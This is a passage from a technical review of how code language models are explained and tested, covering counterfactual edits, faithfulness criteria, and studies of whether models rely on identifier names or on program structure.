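The opposing view is that explanations should not use broken programs, because programmers need to know how a model's output depends on code that somebody might write. They will never give the model nonsense code, and training has not determined how it should respond to such code. Deleting code also doesn't show a developer what to write instead. It can show that a function call triggered a warning, but not which call would have avoided it.

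Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, built a method on this view at Facebook. It explained three classifiers that checked proposed code changes. One predicted whether a change would slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether it might spread tainted data. In their definition, a counterfactual explanation is an edit that meets three conditions:

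- The model's prediction changes.
- The correct answer changes too.
- The edited code is natural, meaning that it could have come from the same source as the training data.

To find such edits, the method hides a token and asks a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks, for likely replacements. It then runs the classifier on each version. If the prediction changes, the replacement becomes an explanation. If no replacement works, the method tries replacing that token together with a second one, and so on. When it replaces an identifier, it replaces every occurrence, because engineers in a preliminary study found partial replacements useless. In one example, a developer had replaced a call to `genStoreHandle` with a call to `genHandle`, and the classifier predicted a slowdown. When the method changed `genHandle` to `genSimple`, the classifier no longer predicted a slowdown.

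These edits are natural, but they need not preserve semantics. The second condition rules out any edit that doesn't change the correct answer. In `count_even`, the language model might replace the `0` in `== 0` with `1`, which makes the function count odd numbers, or rename every `total` to `count`, which doesn't affect what the function does. The method would report either edit if it changed a code model's summary, but only the first would be a counterfactual explanation. The second would expose a weakness in the code model.

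The method can't distinguish these cases because it has no access to the correct answers. Cito and colleagues reply that an accurate model usually changes its prediction when the correct answer changes, so the first two conditions nearly coincide. This reply is weak because the search selects the edits that change the prediction, and the model's mistakes will be overrepresented among them.

Natural code need not work, either. The engineers who tried the method complained about replacements that called methods which did not exist.

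Three software engineers and researchers judged explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. When an explanation looked unreasonable, they took it as a sign that the prediction was wrong. Cito and colleagues do not report how well people judged predictions without explanations.

They also compared the method's explanations with reasons that human experts had given for taint warnings. In 10 of 11 cases, at least one of the top five explanations overlapped with the experts' reasons by half or more. An older method, which removes tokens until the prediction changes, found no explanation in four of the cases. The replacement method gave the shorter explanation that matched the experts', or tied, in 10 cases, and the removal method did so in 2.

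The design of the comparison favours replacement, because Cito and colleagues started with 30 code changes and kept only the 11 for which their own method found an explanation of five tokens or fewer. Agreement with experts is also a doubtful measure of how well an explanation describes a model. If a classifier relies on a shortcut that no expert would think of, a good explanation should differ from what the experts say.

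### Comparing programs that already exist

A researcher can also avoid artificial edits by comparing programs that people have already written in two versions, but the versions may differ in other ways, such as length. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with doCode, a method that uses causal statistics to separate the effect of one difference from the effects of others. The researchers applied it to small language models trained on Java. They mainly measured cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually appear.

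| Comparison | Java methods or pairs | Estimated effect on cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy and fixed code | 64,722 | −0.0003 to −0.00002 |
| Code with and without comments | 6,664 | 0.00003 to 0.0026 |
| Type II clones | 666 | 0.56 to 0.87 |
| Type III clones | 8,097 | −0.27 to 0.11 |

Clones are pairs of code fragments that do the same job. Type II clones differ only in names, literals, types, layout and comments, while Type III clones also differ in their statements. The clone figures measure how the gap in cross-entropy grows with the number of character edits between the two versions, so they can't be compared in size with the figures in the first two rows.

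In the first row, cross-entropy was strongly associated with whether code was buggy, but almost all of the association vanished once Palacio and colleagues adjusted for properties such as the number of subtokens. The Type II result is less secure than it looks, because the estimates fell by about half when the researchers simulated a hidden common cause, and another estimation method gave values below 0.002.

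One doCode experiment did damage the input. Palacio and colleagues masked tokens in 8,299 Python methods and had CodeBERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, restore them. They masked either the tokens belonging to one type of syntax-tree node or the same number of tokens at random. Random masking did more harm to the restored code, and they infer that the model does not fully capture program structure. A simpler explanation may be that some types of node consist mostly of keywords and punctuation, which are easy to restore, while random masking also removes names and numbers.

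### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that applies to both deletion and replacement. It starts with a family of interventions, meaning the kinds of change the explanation is about, and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires its scores to predict what each intervention does to the output:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

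Validity requires that training prepared the model for the changed inputs.

In the invented example from the last section, neutral renaming lowered the log-probability of the right method name by 0.85. An explanation that had predicted a drop of 0.1 would fail on agreement at any tolerance below 0.75. If the model had not been trained on names like `var0`, the test would also fail on validity, and the drop of 0.85 would be hard to interpret.

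SIVAND's fragments, by design, preserve the model's prediction when everything else is deleted. The renaming results suggest that the fragments are also informative about the effect of renaming. But they are not valid inputs for the naming models, which learned from whole methods. Fine-tuning on text with gaps makes such inputs valid for the fine-tuned model. Madsen and colleagues include gaps in the original training instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore text with anything from none to all of its tokens masked, so a missing token is an ordinary input for it. On average, it scores within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

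The replacements of Cito and colleagues probably do well on validity, since a language model chose them for being likely. It is harder to give the explanations credit for agreement, because each one describes only a change that the method has already tried. It can't be wrong about that change, but it doesn't predict what another change would do. A developer who knows that `genSimple` removes the warning still doesn't know whether a third function would. To test agreement, a researcher would have to use the explanation to predict the effects of new replacements and then try them.

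Validity in this sense depends on the training data, not on whether the program compiles. A completion model has probably seen many half-written functions, even though they are broken. The version of `count_even` with `while True` and `iter` runs correctly, but few programmers would write it. Deleting code can therefore produce a valid input even when a semantics-preserving edit does not.

An explanation can therefore use broken programs if the model's training included similar gaps, or if the findings from them also hold for working programs, as the findings about key tokens partly did. Otherwise, a fragment shows only that it was enough to produce the prediction.

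### Why a test needs both kinds of edit

Using only working programs avoids the problem of damage, but a model that gives the same answer to every input would then pass the test. This is because a test that uses only semantics-preserving edits counts an unchanged answer as a good sign. For such a model, the rate of changed answers and the effect E are both zero for every edit.

To see what is missing, write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer and *g*(*x*) for the correct one. After a semantics-preserving edit *s*, the model's answer should stay the same:

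*f*(*s*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

After a semantics-changing edit *c*, it should match the new correct answer:

*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *g*(*c*(*x*))

Suppose four imaginary models have to say whether `count_even` counts even or odd numbers. All four are right about the original. The first two edits in the table preserve what the function does, and the third changes it:

| How the model answers | Function renamed `f` | `for` becomes `while` | `== 0` becomes `== 1` |
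| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "even" | even | even | even |
| Reads the function's name | no answer | even | even |
| Says "even" if it finds `% 2` | even | even | even |
| Follows the condition | even | even | odd |
| *Correct answer* | *even* | *even* | *odd* |

The first two edits expose the model that relies on the name, but the model that always answers "even" and the one that detects `% 2` do as well on them as the one that uses the condition. An unchanged answer can rule out reliance on whatever the edit changed, but it cannot show what the model relies on instead.

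Semantics-changing edits are not enough by themselves either, because a fragile model that changes its answer after any edit would look sensitive to behaviour. The vulnerability detectors that Hort and colleagues tested, which changed their answers after about half of all semantics-preserving edits, would have seemed responsive in such a test. The new answer must also be correct, and the two kinds of edit should be about equally small and natural, or the model may respond to the size or oddity of the change. Both versions should also use neutral function names. After `== 0` becomes `== 1`, the name `count_even` is misleading, so a wrong answer could come from the name or from a failure to read the condition.

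Even a model that passes all three columns might have learned `% 2 == 1` as a phrase that means "odd". A harder edit keeps every token and changes only the tree:

```python
def count_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
        return total
```

The last line is now inside the loop, so the function returns after checking the first number. For `[3, 4, 8]` it returns 0 instead of 2. A model that uses only which tokens are present can't give the right answer for both versions.

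Studies that measure success over many programs are safer than those that count changed answers, because a model that always gave the same answer would fail on most of the programs. But the programs differ in names, library calls and length all at once, so a high success rate does not show which of these the model used.

The doCode results come close to a two-sided comparison, since fixing a bug changes a program's behaviour and a Type II clone preserves it. The bug fixes had almost no effect on the models' cross-entropy, while the clones had a large one. A model that tracks behaviour should show the reverse on a task whose correct answer depends on behaviour, but cross-entropy measures how expected a text is. The same models might have reacted quite differently if the task had been to say what each version returns.

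## The case that code models answer from names

A programmer who picks a bad name sets up a small experiment on every code model that later reads the function. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came across one in a JavaScript animation script:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so the call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model that Google released in 2025, gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers with the original parameter names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not. An automated search for odd behaviour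 found this case, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Why a model would follow names

Names contain information that the rest of the code lacks. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, describe code as having two channels, one for what the program does and one for what the programmer meant. They gave GPT-4o a Python class with names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, and it recognised the game. When they replaced the names with uninformative ones, it described updates to a grid line by line and did not mention Minesweeper.

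Models often can't recover the lost names from code structure alone. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to restore the original names in 51 recent Java projects after automatic renaming. At best, the models recovered 16.42% of the names exactly. That figure slightly understates their performance, since it counts `getResource` as a failure where the original was `getURL`.

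A language model learns to predict text, and in ordinary code a function called `count_even` nearly always counts even numbers, so using its name to predict what it does is sensible. Critics object that models still rely on the name when the code contradicts it.

Neutral renaming can't settle this complaint, because a model that does worse on `var0` and `var1` may only have lost a useful clue. Misleading renaming is a stronger test. Here is `count_even` with names that suit a function for finding the longest word:

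```python
def find_longest(words):
    best = 0
    for word in words:
        if word % 2 == 0:
            best += 1
    return best
```

The function still counts even numbers. If a model's summary is "finds the longest word", the names have outweighed `% 2 == 0`.

### Names chosen to fool a model

The first strong evidence came from deliberate attacks. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, built DAMP, which uses a model's gradients to find a variable name that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer. In a Java sorting method, renaming `array` to `ttypes` changed *code2vec*'s prediction from `sort` (98.54%) to `contains` (99.97%). DAMP produced the chosen wrong answer in up to 89% of cases and some wrong answer in up to 94%. Its targets were small networks of that period, and *WheaCha* also found that the features that decide such models' predictions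 are mostly lexical. But DAMP looks for the worst possible name, so its success rates don't show how often ordinary bad names mislead a model. Some of the names it finds also don't mislead by their meaning. In one C# example, renaming a variable to `scsqbhj` made a bug detector choose the wrong field in a different method.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) ran a related test on language models. The test code begins with a line that swaps two of Python's built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`, so any code after that line has to call `print` to measure a length. This edit changes the program's behaviour, and a model that sticks to the usual meanings gets the answer wrong. Larger models did worse than smaller ones.

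### Face/Off: one program under four sets of names

The most detailed study of ordinary renaming is *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, in which Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) present a framework called Face/Off. It shows a model the same program under four naming conditions:

- **Original:** the programmer's own names.
- **Similar:** names close in meaning to the originals, which CodeBERT helps to choose.
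- **Neutral:** placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
- **Misleading:** names from another, randomly chosen function, the donor. Face/Off matches them to the old names by type and order of appearance.

Face/Off changes only names that the snippet defines. It excludes names exposed to reflection or outside code, and checks that nothing else in the syntax tree has changed. It also replaces the function's name in the accompanying description, though only 2 of the 600 descriptions contained it. Donors can resemble the original function by chance, which would make some of the misleading names less misleading.

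The researchers used four tasks. In code–document matching, the model decides whether a description fits a function, and half of the descriptions belong to other functions. In code search, it ranks functions by how well they fit a query. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives, for example, 100 points if the right function comes first, 50 if it comes second and 33 if it comes third. In summarization, the model describes a function, and a ROUGE-L score measures how much the summary's words and word order match a human-written one. In completion, the model continues a function from its signature and first few lines, without a description of the problem, and unit tests check the result.

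Although the study dates from September 2026, its models are from 2020 to 2024. The larger ones are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The researchers also fine-tuned four small models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) and used an OpenAI text encoder for search. These are some of the results:

| Task and model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
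| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching, Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Search, CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| Search, GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| Summaries, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 17.34 | 15.94 | 14.55 |
| Summaries, CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.24 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| Completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
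| Completion, GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Misleading names gave the lowest score for every model on every task. How much that proves depends on the task.

In the matching task, where guessing would score 50, the models failed mostly by rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.51% of correct descriptions when the code had its original names and 39.18% when the names were misleading, but it still rejected 96.59% of wrong descriptions.

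Scores fall most in code search, which isn't surprising because a search model has to match an English query to a piece of code, and names are the most obvious words the two share. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture as CodeBERT but also uses data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. It lost 48 points, compared with 56 for CodeBERT.

The summary scores are harder to trust because ROUGE-L penalises a correct summary that uses different words from the reference summary. Shen and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 functions with all their tokens in random order, and its score fell only from 18.75 to 15.04. Scrambled code has no behaviour to summarise, so a model can evidently get four-fifths of its usual score from the vocabulary alone. That supports the view that the summaries are based mainly on names, but it also makes the score a poor measure of whether a summary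 is right.

Completion is the exception to the usual order. All four models did better with neutral placeholder names than with similar ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with neutral names than with the originals. Shen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that similar names bring in their own associations, while neutral names are at least consistent. Misleading names lowered the four models' scores by 11 to 29 percentage points.

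These scores are the most objective in the study because they come from unit tests, but a low score may not mean that the model made a mistake. When half of a function is missing, its name is part of the evidence about what the programmer wants. In one example, a function that computes a mean absolute deviation was given the donor's name, `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5 completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers. The line it had already received divides a sum by a length, which is evidence against that reading. But a human programmer might also have trusted the function's name and assumed that the line was a bug.

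### Whether the answers move towards the donor

A fall in the score doesn't show that a model followed the new names, since any odd input might confuse it. Shen and colleagues therefore changed the matching task. The model now sees two descriptions, one of the real function and one of the donor, and has to choose between them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
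| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

The best evidence in the study is that the three models chose the donor's description 21% to 27% of the time when the code had the donor's names, but were almost always right when it had neutral names. Missing information can't explain the wrong choices, because the neutral version was enough to identify the function and the version with the donor's names contains everything in it except the placeholders.

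In the same results, the models still chose the right description about three times in four, so they didn't rely only on the names Face/Off changes. The remaining information isn't purely structural, though, because Face/Off leaves library names and text strings in place, and some of these reveal what a function is for.

With misleading names, the summaries were also more similar to the donor's description than to a random one, but they remained closer to the real function's description.

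Shen and colleagues also replaced one name at a time. Summaries scored 16.78 on average after they replaced the function's name, 18.49 after a parameter and 19.03 after a local variable. Function names appeared 1.1 times per snippet, less often than parameters or local variables, so repetition doesn't explain their larger effect. Renaming the function `count_even` would probably affect the summary more than renaming `total`, even though `total` appears three times.

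### Three controls

Face/Off normally leaves library names alone. To test their influence, the researchers added a line such as `func1 = len` at the top and replaced every other `len` with `func1`. The added line might itself distract the model, so they also tested versions with similar dead code and no further renaming.

On code with its original names, the dead code lowered the matching accuracy of Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini by less than one point, but GPT-3.5's fell from 78.27 to 64.00. Because an irrelevant line alone can lower GPT-3.5's accuracy this much, a drop after some other edit is weaker evidence that it relies on names in particular.

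Hiding the library names lowered all four models' scores by another 2 to 4 points, compared with neutral names plus dead code. The real effect may be larger, because each library name still appears once, in the added line.

The third control concerns the task. Matching, search and summarisation all involve what a program is for, and names are legitimate evidence of that. Shen and colleagues therefore added a question that the code can settle without the name: what is the type of this variable? They chose 317 variables from 217 Python projects. An automatic filter kept only variables whose type follows from nearby code, as it does for `total` in `total = 0`. They removed type annotations and comments, then renamed the one variable, either to a placeholder or to a real name that suggests a different type. The model had to choose among 15 types. The percentages of correct answers were:

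| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.4 |

Neither neutral nor misleading names made a statistically significant difference compared with the original names, for these models or for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini even did significantly better with misleading names than with neutral ones.

Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the answer is available in the nearby code. That is plausible, but the control changes both the task and the number of names replaced. The main experiments changed every eligible name, while the control changed only one and kept the informative names around it. Replacing a single local variable also had the smallest effect on summaries. Renaming everything and then asking for types would separate the two explanations.

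### Telling or training a model to ignore names

Shen and colleagues tested whether prompting could stop models from being misled by bad names. They tried showing the models examples of renamed code with correct summaries, telling them that the names might have changed, and asking them to replace every name with a placeholder before answering. These prompts improved some summaries of misleadingly named code, but none brought the scores back to the level for the original names.

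They also retrained three small models on code with neutral names. These are CodeT5's summary scores:

| Names in the training code | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| Half of each | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

Mixed training (last row) cut the gap between original and neutral names from 5.9 points to 3.4 without lowering the score on original names. A good part of the 5.9-point gap therefore probably came from unfamiliar placeholders, which is the validity problem that Madsen and colleagues describe. The model with mixed training could write a fair summary of code without informative names, but it scored only 12.34 when the names were misleading, so it still relied on names when they were present.

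### Predicting what a program returns

Renaming should not affect output prediction, since `count_even([3, 4, 8])` returns 2 whatever its variables are called. But a model can sometimes predict the output without working through the code. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a Java program computes a binomial coefficient. The model used the method's name, `binomialCoefficient`, to identify the textbook formula and calculated the output from that, without tracing the loops.

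*When Names Disappear* tests both summaries and outputs, on newer models than Face/Off: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2024 and 2025. It uses four kinds of renaming. The first two are neutral and misleading renaming, as in Face/Off, but the misleading names aren't taken from a donor. They simply suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The third kind uses long strings of characters that are hard to tell apart. The fourth uses terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` from medicine.

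The programs come from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest solutions, where the typical name has two characters. GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100, which avoids the problem with counting shared words but depends on GPT-4o's judgement. On ClassEval, renaming lowered the grades for summaries of whole classes by 11 to 29 points, and the grade for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7. On LiveCodeBench, the largest fall was 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's grade rose slightly. A model loses little from renaming if the original names were uninformative.

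For output prediction, the researchers kept only the more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Lookalike | Other field | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
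| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

All 16 renamed scores are below the originals. The paper takes this as evidence that the models rely on names even when they should be following the program. The relative sizes of the drops don't fit that explanation well. If models took their answers from what names mean, misleading names should lower scores the most. But lookalike names caused the largest drop for every model, and misleading names lowered GPT-4o's score by less than one point. A model that traces a program has to keep its variables apart, which is harder when their names are nearly identical. Much of the drop may come from this difficulty.

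On ClassEval the effects were mostly smaller, and Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with neutral names (83.4) than with the original ones (81.1). Each of the 37 programs counts for 2.7 points, so differences of that size mean little.

The paper's memory test is more persuasive. The researchers changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs should also change, then counted how often a model still gave the old output from the published benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did so for 9 programs with their original names, 5 with lookalike names and 3 with misleading names. In those cases, familiar names seem to have led the model to recall a memorised answer. To reduce this effect, the researchers released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with every identifier renamed in each of the four ways. Scores on it are mostly 3 to 7 points lower than on the original.

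Small models that reason before answering show the opposite pattern. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven open models from 2023 to 2025 on 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Only two got more than a quarter of the original programs right. Neutral names barely affected those two, but misleading names lowered one's accuracy from 63.8% to 51.8% and the other's from 45.0% to 34.2%. The accuracy of the 50 computer science students who had done the same tasks in an earlier study fell only from 40.5% to 38.0%.

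The two studies may disagree because of their prompts. *When Names Disappear* told its models to simulate the program step by step. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen averaged over 21 kinds of prompt, including one that limited the response to 50 tokens. A model without room to trace the program may be more likely to guess from the names. Model size is another possible reason, since these two models have 3 and 7 billion parameters.

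### Newer models

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, JavaScript that an automatic tool had scrambled, and asked it to rewrite the code clearly. The program simulates objects that push each other apart. Before scrambling it, Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`. The tool stores such names in an encoded table, so the model had to decode them before it could use them.

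Claude kept wrong names in its reconstructed code in all 8 baseline runs. It also kept them in all 12 runs of a test with four different prompts, one of which warned that the names might be deliberately false. Changing the task worked much better than the warnings did:

| Request | Kept `attraction` | Kept `amplification` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
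| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A second program, which finds the shortest path on a grid, gave similar results. Claude kept an implausible wrong name for a repulsive force, `combustion`, as reliably as it kept `attraction`. But when all the names came from electrical engineering, it replaced them with correct ones.

In 15 of the 17 runs where Claude kept a wrong name, it also described the operation correctly, for instance with a comment about repulsion beside the variable `attraction`. It also corrected wrong names when the code was readable to start with. So the wrong names affected what Claude wrote without preventing it from understanding the program. Keeping them may be reasonable, because someone who asks for the original source back presumably wants the original names, including bad ones. The experiment can't show why the request made such a difference, which would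 take a method that changes the model's internal state, such as activation patching.

These results come from two programs and a few runs per condition. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the tests and was the only judge of the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* tests the most recent models as agents on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from well-known Python projects. It replaces the project's own names with meaningful but unfamiliar ones, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. This renaming lowered the success rate from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Reordering definitions lowered it by at most 3.4 points, and rewriting the code near the bug by at most 2.8. The comparison is tilted towards finding a larger effect for renaming, though, because renaming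 affected the whole project while the other two edits affected only the code that the correct fix would touch.

Agents use names to find their way around a project, which single-function tests don't measure. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent working with the original names searched for a familiar term, found the faulty file at once and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it took 217 actions and submitted the same fix. Across the benchmark, with all the edits combined, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project.

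Part of the advantage of the original names probably comes from memory. For each model, the researchers found signs of prior knowledge in more than 65% of the tasks before the agent had seen any code. They then tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the full set of edits. On the older tasks, the same edits had reduced its successes by about a quarter. A proportional loss on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, so the test is too small to rule out that unfamiliar names also make new tasks harder.

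## The case that code models also use program structure

A model can be misled by names and still use program structure. When Shen and colleagues replaced the names in functions with names from other code, the models still chose the right description about three times in four. Renaming a variable made no significant difference when the task was only to identify its type. Some researchers therefore argue that code models also learn data flow and control flow (which statements run, and in what order), and can still use part of what they learned after names change. A researcher can test this by keeping the names fixed and asking a question that can be answered only from the arrangement of the code.

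### Filling in a missing operator

An early test of this kind used small models that had learned to fill in blanks. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, hid one comparison operator in a Java function and let the model choose among six. They then rewrote the function so that it did the same thing with a different operator. Suppose `count_even` also counted the numbers it skips:

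```python
if n % 2 __ 0:
    total += 1
else:
    skipped += 1
```

The blank needs `==`. In a block swap, the two branches change places:

```python
if n % 2 __ 0:
    skipped += 1
else:
    total += 1
```

After the edit, the correct operator is `!=`, although the program's behaviour hasn't changed. Both versions contain the same names, so a model that uses only the names present will give the same operator for both and get at least one wrong, as will a model that always gives one fixed answer.

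An operand swap works in the same way on a single comparison, turning `low <= high` into `high >= low`. The table gives the percentage of correct operators for 1,425 block swaps and 9,126 operand swaps:

| Model | Block swap: original | Swapped | Both right | Operand swap: original | Swapped | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 48.12 | 29.01 | 1.88 | 52.57 | 12.95 | 10.40 |
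| CodeBERT | 84.64 | 63.65 | 59.04 | 93.47 | 87.97 | 86.83 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 87.97 | 68.34 | 65.19 | 95.32 | 92.14 | 90.66 |

The two code models got both block-swap versions right in about 60% of cases, while RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text, almost never did. In 1,000 simulations, guessing operators at random in proportion to their frequency never got more than 38% right on a single version.

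Renaming local variables to placeholders such as `var1` only slightly reduced GraphCodeBERT's share of pairs with both answers right, from 65.19% to 64.64% for block swaps and from 90.66% to 86.11% for operand swaps. The model also relied mostly on the code after the blank, where a human reader would look. Given only the 50 tokens after the blank, it filled in 82.05% of the original operators in the block-swap set, and adding 50 tokens from before the blank raised this only to 85.13%.

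The models could have memorised common conditions. Ahmed and colleagues searched the training data and found neither version of the condition for 55% of the block swaps. GraphCodeBERT still got both versions right in 53% of those cases, compared with 85% where both versions appeared in the data. Familiarity helps, but it doesn't explain all the correct answers. However, the search covered only the conditions. A model might also have learned a very local kind of structure, such as that `== null` tends to come before a line that creates an object and `!= null` before a line that uses one.

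### Completing a program after an edit

Large language models usually have to write whole lines rather than one operator. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, took correct Python solutions, edited them, and cut the original and the edited version at the same place. A model then completed both, and unit tests checked the results. They used four kinds of edit:

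- **If-else flip:** negate a condition and swap its branches. The cut comes just after the condition, so the model has to write the branches in the new order.
- **Independent swap:** exchange two blocks of code that don't depend on each other.
- **Def-use break:** when a variable receives a second, separate value, give it a new random name from there on.
- **Renaming:** replace variable names with random five-character strings, or shuffle the existing names among the variables.

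The effect of an edit is the share of problems for which the result changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The ten models were versions of StarCoder, Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2, all from 2023. The table gives the lowest and highest effect among them, in percent, for two sets of short problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and for harder contest problems:

| Edit | Short problems | Contest problems |
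| --- | --- | --- |
| Random names | 12–25 | 13–29 |
| Shuffled names | 15–29 | 16–25 |
| If-else flip | 16–25 | 26–33 |
| Independent swap | 5–13 | 5–13 |
| Def-use break | 5–22 | 18–34 |

Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand control flow or data flow. In their main example, StarCoder received a flipped condition but wrote the two branches in their original order, which made the program wrong.

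The same figures also support the view that code models use program structure. They exclude problems that a model failed in both versions, so an effect of 30% means roughly that the model solved both versions of the other 70%. To solve both versions after an if-else flip, a model has to write different code for each. A model that ignored the condition would have failed one version nearly every time.

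Some of the failures may also be due more to rare operators than to control flow. For StarCoder, replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the rate of correct completions by 16.92%, while the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.48%. In its training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. The pairs `==` and `!=`, and `<` and `>=`, showed the same pattern. If the problem were following a negated condition, the model should do about equally badly in both directions.

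The def-use break is a weak test of data flow because, in practice, it renames some occurrences of a variable to a random string. A model may fail because it can't track the data or because the new name is unusual. The figures for short problems also come from only 22 programs.

Increasing model size reduced the effect of random names more than the effect of flipped conditions. On the contest problems, the effect of random names fell from 29% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 17% for the 70-billion-parameter version, while the effect of flipped conditions fell only from 30% to 29%.

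### Reading a variable's role from inside the model

A wrong completion doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. To look for the information directly, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the code from activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each subtoken.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to recognise variable roles. These come from Jorma Sajaniemi's work on the psychology of programming, which sorts the typical uses of variables into eleven roles. Suppose a function adds up the even numbers in a list instead of counting them, so that its central line is `total += n`. The role of `total` depends on that line:

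| Central line | Role of `total` |
| --- | --- |
| `total += n` | gatherer, which combines the values seen so far |
| `total = n` | most-recent holder, which keeps the latest value |
| `total = max(total, n)` | most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value so far |

The name is the same in all three rows. A variable's role is less specific than the program's behaviour, since finding a minimum and finding a maximum both need a most-wanted holder, a variable that keeps the best value found so far.

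The researchers wrote rules that assign roles to variables by static analysis, without running the code, and applied them to 126,926 files in five languages. A human annotator then labelled 660 variables without seeing the rules' output. The rules' labels agreed with the annotator's 86% of the time, but the rules found only 68% of the roles the annotator had assigned. The sample deliberately included hard cases, so these rates don't describe the whole collection.

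The probes used activations from five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at the word `total` in `total += n` are computed without `+= n`, which is needed to identify the variable's role. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, as in `print(total)`, and read the activations there.

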